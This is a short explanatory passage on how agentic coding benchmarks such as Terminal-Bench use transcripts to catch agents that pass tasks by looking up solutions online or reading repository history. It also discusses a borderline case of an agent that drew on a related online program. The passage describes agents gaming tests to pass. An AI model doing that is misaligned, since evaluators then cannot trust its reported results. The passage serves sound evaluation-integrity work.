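Some evaluators now change a run's score based on its transcript. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, every passing run must come with a transcript, and a run that found its solution on the internet scores zero. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter rule for agents whose access to the repository's history can't be switched off. Under this rule, a successful run counts as a failure if the agent used either of two common commands for reading that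 history. The rule is easy to enforce, but it also penalises an agent that read the history only to find out why someone had written the old code.

Web searches are harder to judge. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to reconstruct a graphics program for Terminal-Bench. It found someone else's small program that solved a similar problem and used it as inspiration without copying it. They were reluctant to call this cheating, since finding a related solved problem is an important part of programming. They also point out that blocking the internet would make some Terminal-Bench tasks impossible.
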